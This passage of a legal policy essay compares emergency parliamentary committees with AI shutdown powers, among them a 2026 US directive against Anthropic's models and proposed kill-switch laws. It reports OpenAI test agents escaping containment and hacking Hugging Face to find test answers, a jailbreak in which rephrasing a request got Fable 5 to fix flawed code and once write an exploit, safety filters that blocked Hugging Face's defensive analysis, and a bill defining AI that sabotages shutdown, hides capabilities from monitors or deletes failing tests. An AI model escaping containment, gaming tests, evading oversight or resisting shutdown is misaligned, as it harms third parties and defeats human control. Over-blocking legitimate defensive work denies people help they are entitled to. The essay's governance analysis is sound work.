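The version that became law in April 2021 is simpler. Lars Harms, a member of the state parliament, told parliament in *Der Notausschuss sichert parlamentarische Handlungsfähigkeit in Katastrophenlagen* (2021) that the committee can act only in a disaster or pandemic, and only if parliament cannot reach a quorum and two thirds of the committee's members find that there is an emergency. The text in the law gazette (Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag, 2021) limits the committee to measures needed to keep the state working and bars it from changing the constitution or bringing down the state's premier. According to the Landtag's explanatory notes, parliament must confirm the committee's laws once the emergency is over. Laws passed by the Joint Committee do not need this confirmation.

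Even with these limits, the Neue Richtervereinigung (2020), an association of judges, doubted that any such committee could stand up to the executive in a crisis or replace a forum that meets in public. The first doubt is hard to test, though the committee in the 1966 bunker exercise delayed some of NATO's plans. The loss of a public forum is real, but a lower quorum avoids it.

Sweden's War Delegation, which the West German drafters studied in the 1960s, still exists. It consists of the speaker and 50 other members of the Swedish parliament, the Riksdag, and can replace the full parliament if the country is at war or in danger of war and circumstances require it. In wartime, the members of the Advisory Council on Foreign Affairs, mostly senior parliamentarians, decide whether the delegation takes over. If war is only threatening, the prime minister and six of the council's members must agree.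 If neither parliament nor the delegation can act during a war, the government, rather than the king as before, takes over parliament's tasks as far as is necessary to protect the country and end the fighting.

| Emergency body | Emergencies covered | Who decides that it takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's Joint Committee | Armed attack, or the imminent threat of one | The committee itself |
| Baden-Württemberg's committee | Disasters, serious accidents, threats to the state | The president of the state parliament |
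| Schleswig-Holstein's committee, 2020 draft | Disasters, epidemics, serious accidents, threats to the state | The state's constitutional court |
| Schleswig-Holstein's committee, as enacted | Disasters and epidemics, among others | Two thirds of the committee |
| Sweden's War Delegation | War or danger of war | The members of the Advisory Council, or the government if they cannot meet |

The main objection to the Joint Committee is that it gives itself power. Sweden has the best answer of these, because other legislators decide whether to give its committee power. But "circumstances require" is a looser test than the German one, and the government can decide alone if war keeps the council from meeting.

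Sweden did not use the delegation in the pandemic. Instead, the parties agreed that only 55 of the Riksdag's 349 members would come to vote, in proportion to party strength, while the others kept their right to attend. In 2020 the Bundestag research service saw no realistic way to create such a "mini-parliament" by agreement in Germany. In April 2020 the Riksdag also gave the government temporary powers to close businesses by regulation, provided it submitted each regulation to the Riksdag at once. The government never used these powers, which lapsed that summer. In 2023 a committee of inquiry proposed adding rules for serious peacetime crises to the Swedish constitution, whose emergency rules concentrated on war.

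### A parliament that cannot meet and one that is slow

These cases suggest different remedies for two problems. If deputies cannot assemble, someone has to act in their place, and a committee of legislators is a better choice than the government. If they can assemble but not quickly enough to meet the danger, a committee adds little, because its members also have to be summoned and briefed before they vote. The government can act sooner than any committee, and the full parliament can decide soon afterwards whether the action should continue. The troop rule follows this pattern. The euro panel failed largely because it used a committee to deal with urgency when deputies could still assemble.

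The line between them is not perfectly sharp. Article 115e refers to obstacles to meeting "in time", and the Court in 2012 asked whether the full Bundestag could meet soon enough, so even inability depends on a deadline. The source of the delay helps distinguish them. Bombed railways and sick deputies are outside parliament's control, but parliament can shorten its own committee stages and waiting periods. The research service noted in 2020 that the Bundestag may pass a law with very little committee work or none. South Korea's parliament voted against martial law within hours of its declaration in December 2024.

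Even when a parliament can meet in time, meeting may defeat a measure that depends on secrecy. The 2012 ruling allows a very small body to act in that case, but only on the specific measure that publicity would ruin, and only until secrecy is no longer needed.

In most emergencies involving an AI developer, parliament could still meet but would be slow to act. A legislature that wants to control urgent halt orders should therefore look first at the troop rule, under which the executive acts, the legislature votes promptly and a court can examine the claim of urgency. The rule suits orders to halt a deployed model, because the company can restart the model if the vote fails, much as troops can be brought home. It is less suited to a state takeover of the weights, which is harder to undo.

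The one exception is a large cyberattack, which could cause electronic communications to collapse and might disrupt travel at the same time. Lenz argues that if deputies could attend by video, hardly anything short of such a collapse would stop a parliament from meeting. Unless the cyberattack amounted to an armed attack, the Joint Committee would have no power to act, and a lower quorum would not help deputies who could neither travel nor connect.

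## How governments and companies have halted AI systems so far

A German government can send soldiers abroad in an emergency before the Bundestag votes, but it must ask for approval as soon as possible. The US government also acted without a prior vote in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from two of its AI models, but no law required it to seek one afterwards. Most of the year's other halts involved no legal order. Companies stopped their own systems, blocked someone else's, or received a request from officials.

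### The June directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defending computer systems. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and divert them to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break these safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and outside organisations.

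Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to the think tank CEPA, the model refused to review code containing security flaws for security problems, but cooperated when the researchers asked it simply to fix the code. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that in one case the model also wrote a demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to the White House.

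At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. "Until further notice", the company needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

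The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept running. The UK's AI Security Institute, which was still testing the two models, also lost access.

The models came back in stages. Anthropic's engineers met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted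 the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the public could use it again the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5.

By then Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to its most capable future models, staff to help test them, and computing power. Some of this continued older arrangements, but Anthropic made these promises while officials controlled the return of its two best products, and no statute limited what officials could ask for.

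### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the order. According to the summary in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said a trusted partner had shown that users could get a working cyber weapon out of Fable 5. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when the company refused. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the government based the decision on its own assessment of the risks and not on a phone call.

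Anthropic disputes most of this. It says officials gave it a 90-minute ultimatum with no technical details and never genuinely asked it to cooperate. When it later tested other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration, even its own small Haiku 4.5. Mozilla's technology chief, Krikorian, writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that more than 80 security specialists also called the shutdown reckless.

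Anthropic is not neutral, but its evidence on the Amazon report is better than the government's, because Anthropic named models that others can test and the government has published nothing comparable. The government may have had other reasons for acting. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with it.

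Part of the disagreement is about what should justify a restriction, and Hoefer distinguishes two tests. Under the first, the government restricts a model only if it gives attackers something they cannot get elsewhere, which makes Anthropic's comparison with other models a strong defence. Under the second, a dangerous capability is enough, because nobody can recall it once it has spread, and waiting for proof that it is new may mean acting too late. The second test would cover nearly every frontier model. Hoefer points out that the government already has a centre that tests such models but no published standard for which results lead to which restrictions. A legislature could set that standard before the next case.

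### How an export law came to cover a chatbot

On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order that invited AI developers to submit new models for government review before release. Perez notes that the order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing. Lutnick therefore needed another law to bind Anthropic, and he used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations.

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has used these letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The State, Defense and Energy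 departments review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve these letters. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler confirmed they had not reviewed the one to Anthropic.

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The first provision fits the order badly, because the order required a licence for a Canadian programmer as well as for a Russian intelligence officer. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the worry about foreign intelligence services had a factual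 basis, but it knows of no precedent for using these grounds to cover all foreigners worldwide.

Either provision applies only if Anthropic was exporting something. Exporting usually means sending an item abroad, but under the regulations' deemed-export rule it also includes any "release" of technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. For example, if a company in Texas shows controlled chip designs to an engineer from India, the law treats the designs as exported to India.

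Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating an answer from Fable 5 as a release of its technology to the user stretches the word "release" considerably. The user sends text and gets text back, without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. The export bureau said in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology does not release it, because potential access reveals nothing. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau also said that using software over the internet is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

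One of the government's two possible replies concerns distillation, in which an outsider trains a new model on many of another model's answers and so acquires some of its abilities. The Harvard essay responds that the deemed-export rule does not cover the version of an ordinary program that a computer runs, even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein raises a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool might itself be technology, and the user receives that answer. But this would justify controlling only dangerous answers. To support a ban covering every question a foreigner asks, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate those answers from the rest, a point the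 parties disputed.

The weights are the easiest part of a model to classify as technology. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would mainly affect foreign employees, possibly including researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

No court has ruled on the directive. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June because its developers in Canada could no longer work. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company asked the court to cancel the directive and planned to seek an injunction. Anthropic was not a party. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. The directive ended before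 a judge could rule, just as the German government's evacuation flight from Libya had ended before the Bundestag could vote on it.

### An intrusion without a known source

Four weeks after the directive, staff at another company, Hugging Face, had to stop an AI system without knowing whose it was. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share models and datasets. On 9 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and began breaking into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. The attack lasted until 13 July, according to Fortune (2026).

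Hugging Face's security team detected and contained the intrusion, largely with the help of its own AI tools. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and told the public on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified itself on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended. It had known for part of that time, but accounts differ on how long. Perez writes that OpenAI traced the agents four days after Hugging Face stopped them, while a later Fortune article (2026) says the company did not know of the hack until a week after it occurred.

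An official with full power to halt any AI system could have done little during the attack, because nobody knew which company to order to stop. Only the victim could act, and only on its own servers. A law that lets governments give orders to developers therefore needs a way to quickly identify whose agent is responsible, such as a duty on developers to check their own systems when a victim reports an attack.

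Hugging Face's team tried to analyse the more than 17,000 events it had recorded with leading commercial models, but safety filters meant to prevent attacks blocked the work. In The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the team says it switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. Critics of the June directive had similarly complained that withdrawing the best models takes them away from defenders as well as attackers.

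### Requests and voluntary halts

On 26 June, with Fable 5 still offline, OpenAI announced that it would release its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. The government had asked for this limit and knew who the partners were. Perez describes OpenAI as complying under protest and finds no legal basis for the request beyond voluntary agreements. OpenAI made the models generally available about two weeks later. It was free to refuse the request, but it had just seen a competitor's model go offline. Informal requests are quick and need no statute, but they can lack published terms or an end date, and customers harmed by them have no official decision to challenge in court.

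The request to limit public release also did not address the more immediate danger, which came from internal testing. According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype attacked Hugging Face in July during an internal test with reduced safeguards.

After the attack, OpenAI did more than the government had requested. It shut down and encrypted the prototype and stopped training new models for two weeks. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, its next major model. Under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, it then slowed development and suspended internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, as described in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model's release on 3 September, confirmed that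 Astra had reached the critical level and said that the company had strengthened the safeguards. Later that month OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

These halts applied to internal use and training, which the June directive barely covered. But OpenAI wrote the rule, ran the tests, judged the results and decided when to resume. A company that polices itself can also change the rule when a halt becomes too expensive.

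Some developers want to coordinate how they restrain AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators and coordinated checkpoints for new capabilities. His counterparts at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI backed the idea within a day. Perez objects that such plans address the pace of development but not how to stop a system that is already running.

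### The directive and the Weimar failure points

The June directive shares several of the weaknesses of Article 48, on a far smaller scale.

| Weimar failure point | The directive of June 2026 | Where the comparison weakens |
|---|---|---|
| One person judged and acted | The Commerce Department assessed the risk, issued the order and decided when to lift it | The department acts under a statute that Congress can change |
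| The emergency was undefined | No published threshold for a dangerous model | The power covers only exports, if courts enforce that limit |
| There was no time limit | In force "until further notice" | The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 after 18 days |
| The president could dissolve the body that checked him | No equivalent | A US president cannot dissolve Congress |
| Decrees replaced ordinary lawmaking | A private letter took the place of a public rule | It bound one company and covered two models |
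| The courts deferred | No court ruled on the order | A customer sued within 11 days, and a longer ban might have produced a ruling |

Congress kept all its ordinary powers throughout, which left its members in a stronger position than German deputies in 1932. On 18 June, House members wrote to the Commerce Department about the new use of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). In July, members of both parties questioned Kessler at a budget hearing, where his bureau sought to more than double its enforcement funding.

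In one respect, though, Congress had less power than the Reichstag, which could demand the repeal of a decree by simple majority. Congress would have had to pass a law and then override a veto with two thirds of each chamber to end the directive against the president's wishes.

The directive most resembles the use of Article 48 in that officials stretched the wording of existing law. Presidents used a clause about public safety and order to pass budgets, and Lutnick used a law about exports to withdraw a product from the market. Neither had a law written for the purpose, and both sides of the 2026 dispute could have benefited from one. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a clear statutory process, and Rozenshtein called on Congress to create one. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, is one attempt to do so.

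The order bound only one company, which is some comfort, but a narrow order is also easier to use against a critic. Anthropic was already in court with the administration because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, publicly celebrated the June order. This does not prove that Lutnick acted for political reasons, and the courts have disagreed even about the Pentagon's label. In August a judge in California called the label unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), while a divided appeals court in Washington found the Pentagon justified in excluding Anthropic's models. Without stated reasons or a published threshold, Lutnick could not easily show that he would have treated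 another company the same way.

The directive lasted only 18 days, but it may still matter as a precedent. Later officials reused wording from Ebert's decrees, and Hoefer expects enforcement by letter to have a similar effect, as individual decisions accumulate until they work like a rule that nobody deliberately drafted. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next company submit its models for voluntary review. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the distribution of their models if they did not.

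## Shutdown powers over AI in force and proposed

Lutnick used an export law against Anthropic because Congress had never passed a law for halting AI systems, and few other legislatures have. Perez searched forty AI governance instruments and found a binding requirement to stop something in only seven. In mid-2026, members of the US Congress and the British Parliament proposed powers that would go further than most of those seven.

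### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez collected the national, regional and international instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, along with technical standards and the safety policies of large developers. The survey leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as traffic codes, and laws that only forbid a type of output. An instrument counts if it provides for a halt that goes beyond cutting off a single user, whether by letting a public authority order one, requiring a company to carry one out, or requiring companies to build in the ability to do so.

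Seven of the forty instruments contain a stop requirement: the EU's AI Act, two Korean framework acts, Vietnam's AI law, two sets of Chinese measures and California's AI Transparency Act. That proportion understates how common such requirements are in broader AI law, because thirteen of the forty are US state laws on companion chatbots and nine are technical standards or the commitments of AI companies. The seven make up nearly half of the fifteen national and regional instruments.

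A better reason to call the law thin is that most of these seven only stop a service or one use of a system. Under the Californian act, for example, a provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content, but the system keeps running for everyone else. Chinese regulators can suspend a service, but normally only after warnings and an order to correct the problem. Only the EU act, Vietnam's law and the older of the Korean acts provide a way to stop a system in operation.

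Someone can halt an agent at six places, and none of the forty instruments covers three of them: the servers on which a deployment runs, the processors and the power supply. None provides for a halt at several places at once or sets the order in which to act. The EU act requires that high-risk systems be able to halt "in a safe state" but does not define that state. No instrument specifies when a halted system may restart. Developers' own policies don't fill these gaps. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI promise to delay development or withhold a release in some circumstances, but Perez found no commitment to keep a running model stoppable.

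### The powers in force

Article 93 of the EU act is the only binding provision in the survey that applies directly to general-purpose models. The European Commission can, on its own authority, require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it where the Commission considers this necessary and appropriate. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The power covers only the European market, so a provider could comply by closing access in Europe while still running the model elsewhere and using it internally.

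The EU act relies on private parties to stop high-risk systems in operation. The person overseeing the system must be able to interrupt it, and a company using the system must suspend it if the company has reason to think it presents a risk. No public authority can operate the stop button. Perez objects that the company decides for itself whether it must suspend the system. The duties can also fall on the wrong firm. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its legal provider, while the company that trained the model, and may still run it, owes the new provider only information and technical help.

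Vietnam's Article 12, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. State agencies can also require a temporary suspension, a recall or a reassessment "when necessary", even if the company has not first failed to act. Perez considers this the most complete national allocation of responsibility for stopping AI systems. However, the article does not say how long a temporary suspension can last. Systems already running when the law took effect have 12 to 18 months to comply, but the authorities can act earlier if they find a risk of serious harm.

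Korea's provision dates from 2020 and has the most precise trigger of the three. Under Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can require developers, providers or users to activate an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". An attack that only stole data or money would not qualify. Recipients of the order must comply unless they have good cause not to.

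The Korean draft is odd in two ways. It gave the power to every agency head without naming a lead, so in an emergency several agencies might act, or each might wait for another. It also let the science minister recommend, but not require, that companies build a shutdown function. A company that never built one could presumably cite that as good cause. Korea's newer AI act, in force since January 2026, does not solve this. It lets the minister order a company to end a violation after an investigation, and it funds research into how an emergency shutdown might work.

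### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI identified its agents as the source of the attack on Hugging Face. The text of the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to a company that meets three conditions:

- it operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, or a product that incorporates such a system;
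- it offers that system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar;
- together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The secretary of homeland security would revise these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The secretary would therefore decide which companies are covered, as well as give them orders.

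The secretary can issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The four kinds are sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down; a system's unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage; a system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; and loss of control.

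The bill defines loss of control as a system pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. It gives four examples: disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting such as critical infrastructure, changing its safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. These are serious events, but the definition is not limited to them and has no minimum level of harm. A coding agent that deletes a failing test to make its program look finished is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. On a literal reading, a secretary who wanted to act could find a covered incident at almost any large developer.

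In another respect the definition may be too narrow. It excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack on Hugging Face began as a test. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the exclusion covered the whole attack. The better reading is that agents have left the test once they are on the open internet, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so the act might not cover the incident that its sponsors cite. A separate problem is that OpenAI had not offered customers the research prototype that took part in the attack.

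The trigger also requires that an incident has already occurred, so the secretary could not act on a forecast, however alarming. The bill would probably not have authorised the June directive, which followed a demonstration by researchers rather than a known attack. But the bill does not rule out other ways to order a halt, and the Commerce Department could still send another export-control letter.

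Covered companies would have to maintain the technical capability to do four things:

1. stop inference;
2. terminate users' access;
3. suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use;
4. shut the system down.

In an emergency, the secretary acts through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, and must first consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The order must be proportionate to the incident. It "may include" the four measures, which leaves room for others. The company must preserve the weights and operating data, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied, which the government then verifies. A company that disobeys faces penalties of up to $20 million a day.

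The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but must obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill gives this right only to the company that received the order, so a customer like Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June directive, would need another legal basis to sue.

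Congress would receive a report on the incident, the company and the actions ordered. The bill sets no deadline for the report and does not provide for a vote on the order. It also sets no expiry date for the order and provides no way to lift it other than the company's appeals.

According to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk (2026), Moran and ten other members had cosponsored the bill by 5 October, all but two of them Democrats, and it had not had a roll-call vote. The bill had gone to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity. If both chambers do not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

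### A British clause for data centres

Alex Sobel, a UK Labour MP, proposed a different power in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the campaign group worked with him on the amendment. Eleven other MPs supported it: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent.

The clause, which appears as UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would have allowed later regulations to give the secretary of state, a government minister, the power to direct the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in one. The clause itself would not have created that power. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things: that important networks or information systems had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and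 that the result was a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk meant a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

This threshold is much higher than the American one but more forward-looking, because a likelihood of catastrophe is enough. Unlike H.R. 9917, it covers people who use an AI system as a weapon as well as systems that act on their own. But it has a similar gap. The AI system must be available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services, which would exclude a prototype that a developer runs only for itself.

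Sobel's clause covers practical matters that the US bill omits. The regulations would have to require data centres to install the necessary equipment, set up secure channels for receiving an order and hold regular drills. A secure channel would help an operator tell a real order from a forged one. The operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat before the data centre could resume work. Perez found no such restart rule in any of the forty instruments.

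The minister would have to lay the order and the reasons for it before Parliament within seven days, and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. The order would not need either House's approval and would have no end date. Under the clause, the High Court could cancel or change requirements and award compensation, but as worded this relief applies only at a later stage, when the minister closes premises or switches off systems because an operator is suspected of disobeying. An operator that obeyed the original order would have to rely on ordinary judicial review.

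The Commons debated the bill on 16 June, four days after the US government's directive to Anthropic. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists three votes on amendments, none on Sobel's amendment. The bill passed without it. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reports that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, took up the idea in the House of Lords in September with an amendment he called a "vital safety net".

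The UK government rejected the idea of a kill switch for dangerous AI. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if people could still use or develop it elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report. This is a good argument against relying on a British switch to stop an attack from abroad, but it is weaker when the system runs in a British data centre and is damaging British hospitals, because a local shutdown could end the damage.

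Ministers then chose another approach. On 12 October the AI minister, Narayan (2026), announced in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the government would set up a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents. A week later the government tabled its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with details to follow in secondary legislation. Sobel's version ended with the Commons stage in June. A shutdown power could now enter the bill only through the Lords, and the government could use its Commons majority to remove it.

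### The five powers compared

For the three powers in force, "none reported" means that Perez describes no such rule. General administrative law may still supply one.

| | EU, Article 93 | Vietnam, Article 12 | Korea, Article 60 | US bill H.R. 9917 | Sobel's UK clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Commission considers it necessary and appropriate | Serious incident | Imminent harm to life or body | A covered incident has occurred | Reasonable belief in an AI-related compromise with catastrophic risk |
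| Decision-maker | European Commission | State agencies; companies must also act themselves | Head of any central agency | Homeland security secretary, after consulting two other officials | Secretary of state |
| Legislature's role | None reported | None reported | None reported | Receives a report, with no deadline | Report within seven days, then a debate if possible |
| Time limit | None reported | "Temporary", no length given | None reported | None | None |
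| Court review | EU courts, under general rules | None reported | None reported | Appeals court in Washington, within 60 days | High Court for enforcement action; otherwise ordinary judicial review |
| Conditions for restart | None reported | None reported | None reported | None | Incident report and preventive measures |

The two proposals have better provisions for courts and legislatures than the laws in force, as far as these are known. But none of the five provides for a legislature to vote on a halt, before or after it begins. None sets a fixed date for the halt to end, so a company that wants to restart has to persuade the official who stopped it or win in court.

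### The case for a statutory switch

Supporters argue that a government needs both the technical means and the legal authority before an emergency. Congressman Ted Lieu wants the federal government to have "clear authority and process" for shutting down rogue models (*Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). Without such a process, officials will improvise, as they did in June, or depend on a developer's goodwill. The British government, which rejected the switch, accepts part of this reasoning. Narayan told Parliament that Britain cannot rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their own products.

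Perez offers some evidence on how often a lack of law is the obstacle to stopping an AI system. Two language models from different laboratories classified 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm under rules Perez had set beforehand. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of those incidents.

| Why nobody stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Someone could have stopped it but did not | 340 |
| The technology existed, but nobody had the legal authority | 506 |
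| The technology to stop it did not exist | 126 |

This total is weaker support for new legal powers than it first appears, because it depends heavily on deepfakes and similar content, which Perez chose to classify as a legal problem. In 30 of the 35 cases where a system acting on its own lacked a means of being stopped, the missing means was technical. For those systems, a duty to build a working stop matters more than a minister's authority to order one. H.R. 9917 contains both, but Sobel's clause puts its technical duties on data centres, not developers. The 30 cases are also a poor guide to frontier AI, because 23 of them involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents.

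The 340 unused stops should worry supporters too, because a switch does nothing if the person in charge of it doesn't notice the danger or is unwilling to act. Sobel's drills may therefore be more useful than another legal power.

### The case against

Shutting down a model can hurt people who have done nothing wrong. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the question of how businesses would keep working if the government stopped a model they depend on. In June, customers lost access to Fable 5 within hours because of a problem that involved very few of them. If a hospital uses a model for triage, a sudden shutdown may be more dangerous than the fault that prompted it.

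H.R. 9917 only partly addresses this problem. When writing rules on shutdown capability, the secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require companies to be able to move users to a backup or an earlier version of the model. The section on emergency orders omits both points and requires only that the action be proportionate. A duty to try the narrowest effective measure first would be an easy improvement, since suspending one account or pattern of use would spare most customers. Sobel's power to close a whole data centre is blunter, since it could also cut off tenants that do not use AI.

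Attackers might also use the switch. MPs raised this worry in the debate for which Sobel had tabled his clause, although they were discussing other technology. Westminster Brief's transcript of the debate, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), records one member recalling that Norway and Denmark had discovered kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China, which could potentially have let someone abroad disable their public transport. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, warned that a hostile state could devastate several sectors at once by activating such a switch.

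How far this objection applies to AI depends on who operates the switch. H.R. 9917 leaves the controls with the developer, and developers can already turn off their own models, as Anthropic showed in June. The bill would therefore add little for a hacker to seize. A forged order is a more realistic danger, and the bill has no procedure for verifying orders. The objection is much stronger against the chips that Nitzberg described, which stop unless the authorities keep sending approvals. An attacker who blocked those approvals could shut down every computer that relied on them.

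Officials might also misuse the power. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the British government's October amendment, which contains no kill switch, would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Officials would be more tempted to misuse a power to switch products off, particularly against a company that has criticised the government.

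H.R. 9917 would improve on the June directive, which had no published threshold. A secretary using the new power would have to identify an incident, report to Congress and defend the order in court. But the bill's broad definition of loss of control weakens the requirement to identify an incident. The secretary would also determine that an incident had occurred, choose the remedy and hear the first appeal, and both officials whom the secretary must consult serve the same president.

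Sobel's clause has a stricter threshold and belongs to a system where the Commons can bring down a government. Congress can remove a secretary only by impeachment. As with the June directive, it would have to override a veto to end an order the president supported.

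## The case for a Joint Committee over AI, premise by premise

A committee like Germany's could give legislators a vote on a halt, which none of these five shutdown powers does. Nobody seems to have argued for one in print, so the argument below is assembled from what different writers have said about AI risk, emergency powers and parliaments.

1. Some AI emergencies require binding orders within hours.
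2. Without a law prepared for such orders, governments will stretch powers made for other purposes.
3. A full parliament is too slow to deal with these emergencies, so a small body of legislators must stand in for it.
4. Limits written in advance will hold when the emergency comes.
5. A committee drawn from all parties will stop the government from abusing the power.

Conclusion: legislatures should set up a body like the Joint Committee and give it authority over emergency orders to AI developers.

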